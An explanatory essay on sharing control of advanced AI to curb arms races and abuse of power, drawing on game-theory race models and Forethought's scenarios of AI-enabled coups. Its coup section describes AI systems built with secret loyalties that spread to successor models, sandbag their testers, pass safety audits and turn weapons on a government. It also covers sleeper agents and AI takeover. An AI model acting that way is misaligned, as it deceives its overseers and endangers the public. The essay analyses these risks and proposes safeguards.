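# Shared Control of Advanced AI as a Safeguard Against Abuse of Power and Arms Races

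## What shared control of AI means and the argument for it

Shared control of advanced AI is the idea that several parties, rather than one, should decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems. At the end of 2026, a few people at a few companies make those decisions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both in November. In June, *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) placed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI within a few months of one another. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company appoints four of its seven directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board. The chief executive ordinarily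 decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the foundation's safety committee can halt the release. Stokel-Walker (2026), who describes both arrangements in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not find in Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

People are interested in shared control because they worry about abuse of power and an arms race. Whoever commands an AI system that can do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers no longer needs those people's cooperation, which makes power easier to abuse. If only one party can have that control, every rival has a reason to get it first and to skimp on safety in the process.

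An AI system's principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it is meant to follow. Under shared control, no principal can decide alone how to build or use the system. A company can count as one principal as long as its people act together. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, doubt that its people will stay united once a system becomes powerful. The system's makers may discover that they disagree about what to do with it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. Outsiders will also want to own the system or have a say in it. On this view, people will demand shared control whether or not anyone has prepared for it.

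### Four things that parties can share

Under *joint instruction*, one AI system takes in the beliefs and values of several principals and acts for all of them. A theorem gives part of the answer to what such a system should do when two principals disagree about facts as well as aims. In practice, Critch and Krueger note, a system serving a committee may have to predict what the members would decide if they had time for a much longer meeting. But the members also need to discuss the system where it cannot listen. Otherwise, a member who suspects that it is pursuing the wrong aims may keep quiet, for fear that it would learn of a failed proposal to shut it down and make a later shutdown harder.

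An *approval* rule requires at least k of n named parties to agree before the system does something. If all of them must agree, each has a veto. In the simplest version that Critch and Krueger mention, a computer runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. They also imagine a trade between two laboratories. The Alpha Institute is worried about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new technology, so it gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for the same control over Beta's.

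An approval rule needs some provision for disagreement. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, vote through a single share, and if a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

*Access* means being able to use the system's abilities. Anyone who pays for a chatbot has some access but no say in what the company builds next. Access matters mostly for protection. Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and that eventually every country's military will need it too. A state without access would then depend on the goodwill of those who had it.

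The *gains* are the profits and other benefits the system brings, and they are easy to separate from decisions. Amazon and Google own Anthropic stock with the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. The founders' joint share and the trust's share carry votes but no economic rights, according to Lichtenberg.

Who controls an AI depends only on who can instruct it and whose approval is required. A company could sell access to everybody and give away all its profits, yet still have sole control. Sharing access and gains does reduce what a rival loses by coming second, so it may slow a race, but it doesn't guard against abuse of power.

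### Expected payoff and equilibrium

Arguments about AI races use two ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. The *expected payoff* of a choice is its average worth, calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A bet with a 70 per cent chance of paying 100 and a 30 per cent chance of paying nothing has an expected payoff of 70. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice, though the result may not be good for any of them.

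Suppose two companies are building an AI system, and sole control of it is worth 100 to whoever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each can work carefully or hurry. A company that hurries always beats a careful one, and two that work at the same pace each win half the time. Hurrying also risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The risk is 30 per cent if one company hurries and 50 per cent if both do. In the last column of the table, the only change is that the companies have agreed to share control whoever wins, and each half is worth 50.

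| What the companies do | Risk of disaster | Expected payoffs, winner has sole control | Expected payoffs, both share control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 0% | 50 each | 50 each |
| One hurries, the other is careful | 30% | 70 for the one that hurries, 0 for the other | 35 each |
| Both hurry | 50% | 25 each | 25 each |

Under sole control, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a company can expect 70 by hurrying and 50 by taking care. If the rival hurries, it can expect 25 by hurrying and nothing by taking care. So both hurry, and each can expect 25, half of what it would have had if both had taken care. Neither can escape this outcome alone, since a company that slows down by itself gets nothing. Under shared control, each company does better by taking care. It can expect 50 rather than 35 if its rival is careful, and 35 rather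 than 25 if its rival hurries.

All of this assumes that the winner keeps its word. If it might instead keep everything, hurrying against a careful rival is worth between 35 and 70, depending on how likely that is. In this example, if each company puts the probability that a winner will honour the deal below four in seven (about 57 per cent), hurrying is again better than being careful, and the agreement no longer prevents the race.

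### How sharing could weaken a race

Critch and Krueger start from a race much like the one under sole control. Two teams compete, each hoping that being ahead will bring wealth or power, and each takes risks that look irresponsible from society's point of view. Even if the teams understand the dangers, they may still shift effort from safety to capability to beat each other. Rushing also makes it harder to guard a system against theft or accidental release.

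They argue that part of the pressure to race comes from how the technology works. If several parties cannot easily control one system, a party that wants any influence over its first uses has to build its own before the others do. Developers could instead design a system to take in the beliefs and values of several users. A party could then gain influence by joining, and would have less reason to race. They set the demanding condition that joint oversight be easy and appealing enough for companies and governments to prefer it to the advantage of moving first.

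Overconfidence is an obvious obstacle to a deal. Suppose each of the two companies in the table is certain it would win even if both hurried. Each would then expect a payoff of 50 from an all-out race instead of 25. Careful sharing also offers 50, so neither company sees anything to gain from a deal, even though at least one of them is wrong about who would win. Critch and Krueger suggest a trusted third party that would help the teams settle in advance which of them would probably win. The teams could then combine their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence over the joint venture.

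The argument addresses only one motive for racing, the fear of having no say. A company that wants to be first for the sake of sales would still have reason to hurry. So would any capable developer outside the arrangement, which would give members a reason to race against it. Critch and Krueger propose the idea as a research objective and did not test it. They write only that sharing control would relieve the pressure "somewhat".

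If each rival had a powerful AI system loyal to it alone, everyone would have a say without joint decisions, but this would not prevent conflict if the rivals' interests diverged, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Each system would pursue the interests of the rival it served.

### How sharing could restrain a reckless party

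Shared control might also help when there is no race. Critch and Krueger imagine two groups, such as states or companies, with somewhat different beliefs and values. Each would expose the public to some danger to pursue its own goals. One might even accept some risk of human extinction to further a political agenda it considers important. But a catastrophe would hurt both groups, so if they oversee the same system, both would argue for public safety, while only one would argue for each private agenda. A committee should also make fewer honest mistakes, because its members can pool what they know.

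How much protection shared control gives depends on the decision rule. Adding overseers makes the public safer if each one can block a use of the AI, but less safe if each one can go ahead alone. Suppose that each of three overseers, judging independently, has a 20 per cent probability of favouring a particular reckless use. If all three must consent, the probability that it goes ahead is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the probability is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single overseer.

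Shared control can also block beneficial uses of AI. If three parties must all agree, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of favouring a beneficial use, that use will be approved only about 51 per cent of the time.

Shutdown is the hardest case because stopping a system can be either cautious or dangerous. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems should shut down only if every overseer agrees, while others should shut down if any one overseer orders it. An overseer who can order a shutdown alone can act quickly when the rest are complacent. But that overseer, or an intruder who gains access to the mechanism, could also threaten to switch off a system that a whole society depends on. Critch and Krueger would therefore give this power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable. They also warn that if overseers with doubts stop the system too often, it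 becomes useless and nobody has a reason to keep sharing it.

The argument has a gap whatever rule is chosen. Two governments that would both suffer from a runaway AI system have a common reason to prevent one, but they have no such reason to protect a third country that both would like to exploit.

### The pitfalls

Critch and Krueger's own list of pitfalls includes a problem close to that gap, which they call collusion. Institutions that work together can gain too much power over other institutions or the public. They concede that sharing control may be hard to reconcile with antitrust law, which exists to prevent such collusion. Critics raised this objection in September 2026, warning that a joint slowdown by the largest AI companies could consolidate those companies' power just as others were trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies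 bigger*.

The figure of 0.8 per cent holds only if the three overseers judge independently. Groupthink, in which members bend their own beliefs to fit the prevailing view, undermines that independence. If two overseers always follow the third, the probability goes back up to 20 per cent, and the committee protects the public no better than one person would. Critch and Krueger think collaboration could either reduce or increase groupthink. It exposes people to views from outside their own institution, but it may also lead the institutions to see themselves as one large group.

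They also warn that responsibility can become diffuse when a danger concerns everyone. This counts against the claim that each new overseer adds an advocate for safety, since each may assume that another will speak up. Hammond and colleagues list a similar diffusion of accountability among the implications of many AI systems acting at once.

The remaining two pitfalls concern day-to-day operation. Fragility arises when institutions depend on one another, so that the failure of one puts the others at risk. For example, if two companies jointly run a system and one goes bankrupt, the system could fail too. Interference arises when institutions' operations interact in unexpected ways that cause errors.

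Negotiations over shared control may also fail before a system is built. Critch and Krueger discuss systems whose main purpose would be to protect the public, such as one that monitors manufacturing worldwide for signs that some group could soon build a destructive technology. Such a system would be open to abuse, so many countries would insist on helping to govern it. If they cannot agree on terms, nobody builds the system, so it cannot be misused but it also cannot protect anyone.

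Critch and Krueger leave open the question of when joint governance works better than separate governance. For lessons, they point to organisations that have run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents, including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a large California fire department. But most of these answer to a single chain of command, so we can probably learn more from them about careful operation than about dividing power between parties that distrust each other.

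Arrangements in which such parties divided power, or tried to, are more relevant, as are models and designs that show how they might. They can be compared on three questions. The first is what the parties shared, which could be the right to give instructions, the right to approve decisions, access or gains. A partner with a right to half the profits may still be unable to stop a launch. The second is what held the parties to the arrangement once one of them stood to gain by leaving. It could be law, a technical lock, mutual dependence or only a promise, and the two companies in the table raced or took care depending on how far they trusted a promise. The third is what drawbacks the sharing had, whether delay, good uses blocked by a veto, or power that the members gained over everyone else.

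## A coup carried out with AI: the 2025 Forethought scenario

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, AI could remove that protection by letting a few people, or even one, seize a country without the support of any soldiers.

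The scenario involves AI systems that would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, hacking and public administration, and could control robots that replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought considered these abilities far beyond those of existing systems. AI has since come closer to some of them. In June 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems were finding so many vulnerabilities in important software that developers had to rely on AI to patch them in time.

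*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a short version of the same work, compares an AI takeover, in which a superhuman system seizes power for itself, with an AI-enabled coup, in which the system seizes power for the small group that controls it. Making AI do exactly what its controllers want would therefore not remove the danger, and might even help someone plotting a coup. Davidson and his co-authors add that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

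### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist, so a ruler who wants to do something outrageous must first find enough people willing to help.

A general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and end up with a state that governs badly. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that AI might offer two ways out. A dictator could use it to watch subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending, or to replace them altogether.

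Gunitsky opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king has his mechanical body extended through his whole capital, so that nobody is left to betray him. Then he falls asleep, and his own dreams begin to plot against him. Forethought sees a similar risk for plotters who use AI, who might stage a successful coup with systems that only seemed to obey them and then lose power to those systems.

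If the systems did obey, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, since AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup. This would leave nobody in a position to object, so Forethought fears that such a regime could last indefinitely.

An individual with enough AI could do what now takes a large organisation. Today, someone who wants to design a weapon, run a propaganda campaign and search a constitution for loopholes must recruit specialists, any of whom might reveal the plan. Forethought estimates that if AI systems come to use computation as efficiently as the human brain, a leading company could perhaps run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Most individuals would control only a tiny part of this workforce,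 because somebody else would own the computers.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Economic power in general is still much more dispersed. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. But employees can now restrain an AI company by threatening to leave, and they would lose that power if the company could do without them.

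Governments would gain as well. They often have legal powers they hardly use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could watch many more people and enforce neglected laws only against its opponents. If it relied on taxes from AI companies, it would also depend less on its citizens' prosperity, a problem already familiar in countries rich in natural resources.

AI can also help people resist authoritarian rule. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but that activists also use it to organise and autocrats now find corruption harder to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as an instrument of authoritarian rule. However, activists can keep up only if their AI is roughly as good as the government's.

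### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought names three conditions that would make a coup much more likely: AI systems openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to dangerous abilities.

Open loyalty could come about without a plot. A company might train an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers might want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers might object that this would make it less productive. If no law forbids building a hidden loyalty into the next model, the system would then build one on request.

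An army could make a similar mistake. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when they conflict. This is hard to decide even with good intentions, because the head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. An army that fears an imminent war may also decide it has no time to settle the question.

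A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one party against the system's stated duties. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they have a chance to act on it. In 2025, giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would have taken a great deal of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive could tell them to build in the loyalty. Since each generation of models would help build the next, it could pass the loyalty on.

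Exclusive access could arise because there are fewer leading developers, or because fewer people within each developer can use the best models. The number of developers may shrink as costs rise or if a government merges them. Within each developer, companies will have good reasons to keep superhuman hacking or weapons design capabilities from the public and even from most employees. This caution increases the risk of a coup, because a chief executive could still demand unrestricted access in the name of productivity, or a head of state could do so in the name of national security.

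Each condition makes the others easier to bring about. AI systems that openly obey a chief executive can build secret loyalties into later models. A secretly loyal model can give its beneficiary exclusive access to its full abilities by performing worse for everyone else, including its testers. A head of state with the only superhuman AI political adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

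### From chief executive to head of state

One of Forethought's routes takes the head of an AI company to power through the country's own armed forces:

1. The company automates its research. The AI systems that replace its engineers obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells them to make the next model secretly loyal. They do all the work, so no employee sees it happen.
3. The new model helps to develop its successors and passes the loyalty on. Every generation does well in safety tests.
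4. The armed forces, worried about a foreign rival, buy autonomous weapons developed with the company's AI, which is much better than anyone else's. Their inspectors find nothing wrong, partly because nobody outside the company has the expertise to detect such a loyalty.
5. The chief executive gives the order, and the weapons turn on the government.

The plot would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening. But all five steps would have to succeed. If each had a 50 per cent chance, given the success of the ones before it, the plot would work about 3 per cent of the time. If each had a 70 per cent chance, it would work about 17 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but even an imperfect safeguard can help, because halving the chance of any single step also halves the chance that the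 coup succeeds.

Forethought also describes how a company that supplies no weapons could stage a coup. Its AI systems take over all its employees' work and produce years' worth of inventions in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and fills the country with factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build thousands of tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials.

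Nobody could build a private army like this today, because it would take many people a long time and the authorities would notice. In Forethought's scenario, the factories operate openly and only the plan to convert them is secret, so Forethought wants governments to monitor what a factory could make as well as what its owner says it is for.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

Both routes assume that one company is far ahead. The top companies were only a few months apart in 2026, but Cotra thinks a lead that small could be enough. If AI comes to do most AI research, progress may become much faster, and a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in capability. If progress became ten times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

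Cotra argues that at that point other companies' systems might be useless against the leading company's, and people might have to depend on Claude, for example, to protect them from Claude. If the leading company sold its AI to the police and the army, both would rely on a single supplier whose systems might be loyal to its chief executive. If the company kept its best AI to itself, it might develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

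The argument depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. If the speedup is smaller, rivals could catch up and governments would have time to respond. Cotra gives no probability for a company overpowering a state, though she sees "a good chance" that a small lead turns into a vast one.

The obvious way to prevent one company from becoming too powerful is to keep several companies equally advanced, though Cotra considers this difficult to arrange. It could also make an AI takeover more likely, because a company with rivals close behind has less time to make its systems safe.

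### The 2026 estimates

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, in which the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimated the likelihood of these dangers. The main estimate is a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

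Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies contribute about 8 percentage points.

The figures are one person's judgement. To produce them, nonplus combined direct guesses with a simple model, whose inputs were guesses about smaller questions. Such a model can keep guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence. There is no record of similar events to check the results against, and nonplus gives wide ranges around them. The figures are also conditional on both assumptions holding. A reader who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of that would put the probability at about 14 per cent instead of 23, plus something for the cases in which they don't hold.

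The 23 per cent also does not measure the risk of a coup, because an autocracy could win the AI race without overthrowing anyone. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, described another possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections would continue, and voters, who would be getting rich, would choose whoever offered them the most. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

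The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total because it rests on an argument that others can examine. nonplus ranks company leaders lower because a company's home government would probably notice the company growing dangerously strong and could then intervene. Forethought and Cotra give reasons to doubt both claims. A company could hide how capable its best models are, and a government that depended on the company's AI for its defence might no longer be able to intervene. If so, the 8 per cent estimate is too low.

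The partnership between a head of government and a company poses a problem for advocates of shared control. If neither partner could act without the other, they would share control of the AI, yet such a partnership is one of the two most likely routes to rule by a few people. A second party is a useful check only if it would lose something by going along with the abuse.

### Ways to spread the power

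Forethought's remedies would make a plotter need other people's cooperation again. For example, Forethought proposes that armed forces buy their AI from several developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI cannot spread to every weapon. Buying weapons from several manufacturers would not be enough if they all used the same developer's AI to design them, because that developer could subvert all the weapons.

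If one developer is well ahead, an army that divides its orders has to accept some second-best weapons, which is hard to justify during an arms race. Dividing orders also doesn't guarantee safety. With four equal suppliers, a plotter who had subverted one would control a quarter of the weapons, and that might be enough for a coup unless the rest were ready to be used against the plotter.

Another proposal would let each officer command only a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted a large force would still need human subordinates to obey. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only if several officials approved, perhaps subject to a court's veto. Engineers could build this approval rule into the system by splitting the keys among the officials.

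Nuclear weapons offer a precedent, since they also put overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes three safeguards that nuclear states use. They authenticate orders, limit how much of the force a single compromised post can reach, and check the orders themselves by requiring the consent of more than one party or by letting subordinates refuse illegal ones. Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their own control. Checks on orders would do the most to stop a coup from the top, but they are also the hardest to introduce, because commanders often resist them and usually have to agree to them.

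Forethought recommends that AI companies assign different stages of development to separate teams and have several people review all the code. To detect tampering, it suggests that companies compute a digital fingerprint of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, when training ends and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If someone later alters the weights, they will no longer match the fingerprint. This check can't detect a loyalty that was already present when training ended, so companies also need auditors to look for one.

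Research on such audits is at an early stage. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a study Forethought wants auditors to build on, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only question the model, while the others could also examine its training data and internal workings. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and records of its development. A real case would be harder, though, because human researchers planted the aim in this experiment, whereas a plotter might have help from an AI system more capable than any the auditors have.

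Forethought therefore wants auditors to have the company's best AI for research as well. It also wants legislators from all the major parties to know what the most powerful models can do, who is using them and with how much computing power. Companies and governments could also write vetoes over dangerous projects into their contracts. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would check that companies met both requirements.

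Many of these checks require at least two developers of similar ability, because a sole developer would have no comparable developer to examine its models. Forethought therefore opposes merging the developers into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

### Whether wider access would arm criminals and rivals

An AI system that can help a legislature resist a coup may also be able to help a terrorist or a hostile state. The more people who can use it, the more likely one of them is to misuse it or let it leak. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten such organisations and about 63 per cent with a hundred.

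Forethought replies that the choice is not between one user and everybody. A few trusted bodies can have access to a dangerous ability while others monitor how they use it, and most abilities are harmless enough to release to the public. Its recommendations vary with the ability:

| Ability of the AI | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
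| Hacking | At first only those who secure critical systems, under close monitoring, and others later |
| AI research | Employees of the company and outside auditors |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public if possible, and otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Forethought does not consider a complete ban on using a dangerous ability automatically safe. If the ability exists but nobody may use it, the first person to get around the restrictions will be the only one using it.

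Sharing AI abilities widely works better for some abilities than for others. If many people have good strategic advice, nobody gains much of an advantage from it, and Forethought expects no catastrophe from sharing it widely. Hacking ability is harder to share safely, because any flaw an AI system finds for someone to repair is also a flaw an attacker could use. Giving defenders a head start helps only if they repair the important systems before others get the same ability. Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever they use internally would shorten or eliminate that head start. It would do more to prevent a secret advantage than Forethought's plan would, but with a higher risk of misuse.

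Trusted users can use a model on the developer's computers without having a copy of its weights. Others can then log what they do, and a leaked password is easier to cancel than a stolen copy of the weights. But whoever runs the computers can cut these users off, perhaps in the middle of a coup. Trusted users also need enough computing power, because a parliamentary committee running a few copies of a model could not compete with a chief executive running millions of copies of it.

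### Whether a leader would remove the safeguards first

Anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to abolish the rules against it. A chief executive could dismiss the auditors, and a president could declare an emergency and take sole command of the army's robots. Forethought admits there is "a real risk" of this and gives several replies.

One reply is that some safeguards are outside the control of the person they restrain. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and a company cannot abolish public oversight. People have a reason to resist a leader who tries to take away their access or their part in decisions. This is more convincing for a chief executive, who is subject to the law, than for a head of state, who may be able to change it or put pressure on a supplier. The reply is therefore weakest for heads of government, who account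 for most of nonplus's risk estimate.

Forethought also argues that safeguards last longer if they place little burden on researchers. A leader has a plausible excuse for scrapping a security rule that slows research down, but an attempt to remove one that hardly affects it looks suspicious. The attempt may then serve as a warning, if somebody is in a position to act on it.

Another reply is that many of the people who might seize power may not be planning to, and would do it only if they had an easy opportunity. Safeguards that a determined plotter could defeat might still prevent most attempts by keeping such opportunities from arising. Forethought offers this as a hope and has no evidence of how common opportunists are compared with determined plotters.

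Finally, Forethought points out that nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support rules that protect them from one another. That reason will weaken if one company or government pulls clearly ahead, because its leader will have less to fear from the others and more to lose by accepting limits.

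## A two-team race for one prize, and what sharing the prize changes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how the size of a lead and the stakes of winning affect the precautions that rival AI developers take. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a *capability*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its *score* is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3.

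The winner's safety is also the probability that its system works without disaster. In this example, the reckless team wins the race and then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The loser's precautions make no difference, because nobody uses its system.

A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's system works, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how bad a rival's victory is, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The only disaster in the model is an accident, but enmity can reflect the risk of abuse of power, since a team that expects its rival to abuse a victory will have a higher e.

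### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing one just under 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.4. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is only 0.3, because it values a rival's success at 0.5 and that success has a 60 per cent chance of happening. So the second team cuts its precautions to overtake, and the leader has to cut its own in response.

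The teams stop cutting safety when the leader's safety is down to 0.4. To win at that point, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and it can already expect a payoff of 0.2 by staying behind.

The same reasoning works for any lead L. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win only with a safety below s − L. It has no reason to try if staying behind is worth at least as much, that is, if (1 − e)s ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the other team a reason to overtake, so it chooses L/e, or 1 if L/e is greater than 1. When enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety of only 0.2. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

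To find the overall risk, suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Small leads are then more common than large ones, and the average lead is one-third. The risk of disaster for a given lead is 1 − L/e, or nothing if the lead is larger than e. Averaging over all possible leads gives

risk = ∫₀ᵉ (1 − L/e) × 2(1 − L) dL = e − e²/3.

The risk is therefore about 67 per cent when enmity is 1, 42 per cent when it is 0.5 and 23 per cent when it is 0.25. The model lets us compare one arrangement with another, but these figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure real companies on these scales.

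More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader usually has a smaller lead over the nearest rival. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge. Forethought's worry about coups is a reason against mergers, since a merged team has no equal to check it.

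### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for the same two teams:

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

The race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has to choose one level of safety for every possible race, including those it would have won anyway, while a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions for that race. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information".

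These results don't imply that AI companies should keep their progress secret. It is hard to keep teams from knowing even their own capability, and the last two columns show that when enmity is moderate, teams that know only their own capability run a greater risk than teams that know both. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

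The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, the added danger in some races is outweighed by the races that become safer because the teams learn they are far apart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that keep adjusting their speed and finds that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

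### Giving up part of the prize

A *windfall clause* is a promise by an AI company to donate a large part of any enormous profits it eventually makes from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies sign it before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The donations were meant to support people who lose their jobs to AI and to prevent extreme inequality. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues to examine whether it could also make a race safer.

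Let t be the fraction of the prize that the winner gives up, and let d measure how much the teams dislike the way that shared part is used, on the same scale as enmity. If d is 0.2, a team values money spent on the agreed causes 80 per cent as much as money it keeps.

If the winner's system works, the winner now gets (1 − t) + t(1 − d), or 1 − td. The loser gets (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d), which is lower by e(1 − t). Without sharing, the winner got 1 and the loser got e less. Dividing the new gap by the winner's new payoff puts the two races on the same scale:

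effective enmity = e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

The teams take the same precautions they would take without sharing if their enmity were this low. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by the effective enmity.

Suppose that e is 1, the winner gives up half the prize and d is 0.2. Effective enmity is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

| | Winner keeps everything | Winner gives up half |
|---|---|---|
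| Worth of success to the winner | 1 | 0.9 |
| Worth of the winner's success to the loser | 0 | 0.4 |
| Risk of disaster | 67% | 45% |
| Expected payoff for each team before the race | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Before they know their capabilities, the two teams are equally likely to win, so each can expect a payoff of 0.65, the average of 0.9 and 0.4, if there is no disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is 55 per cent. If the risk of disaster had stayed at 67 per cent, sharing would have raised the expected payoff only to 0.22. Most of the benefit of sharing comes from the lower risk of disaster.

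If the winner gave up everything, effective enmity would be zero, both teams would choose complete safety, and each would have an expected payoff of 0.8. The alternative is an expected payoff of 0.17 from a race that usually ends in disaster. Bova and colleagues find that teams have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous, whether because there are more rivals, enmity is higher, or the teams are closer in capability. They advise policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to get companies to sign.

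A company might still prefer to stay out and let the others make the sacrifice. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs it.

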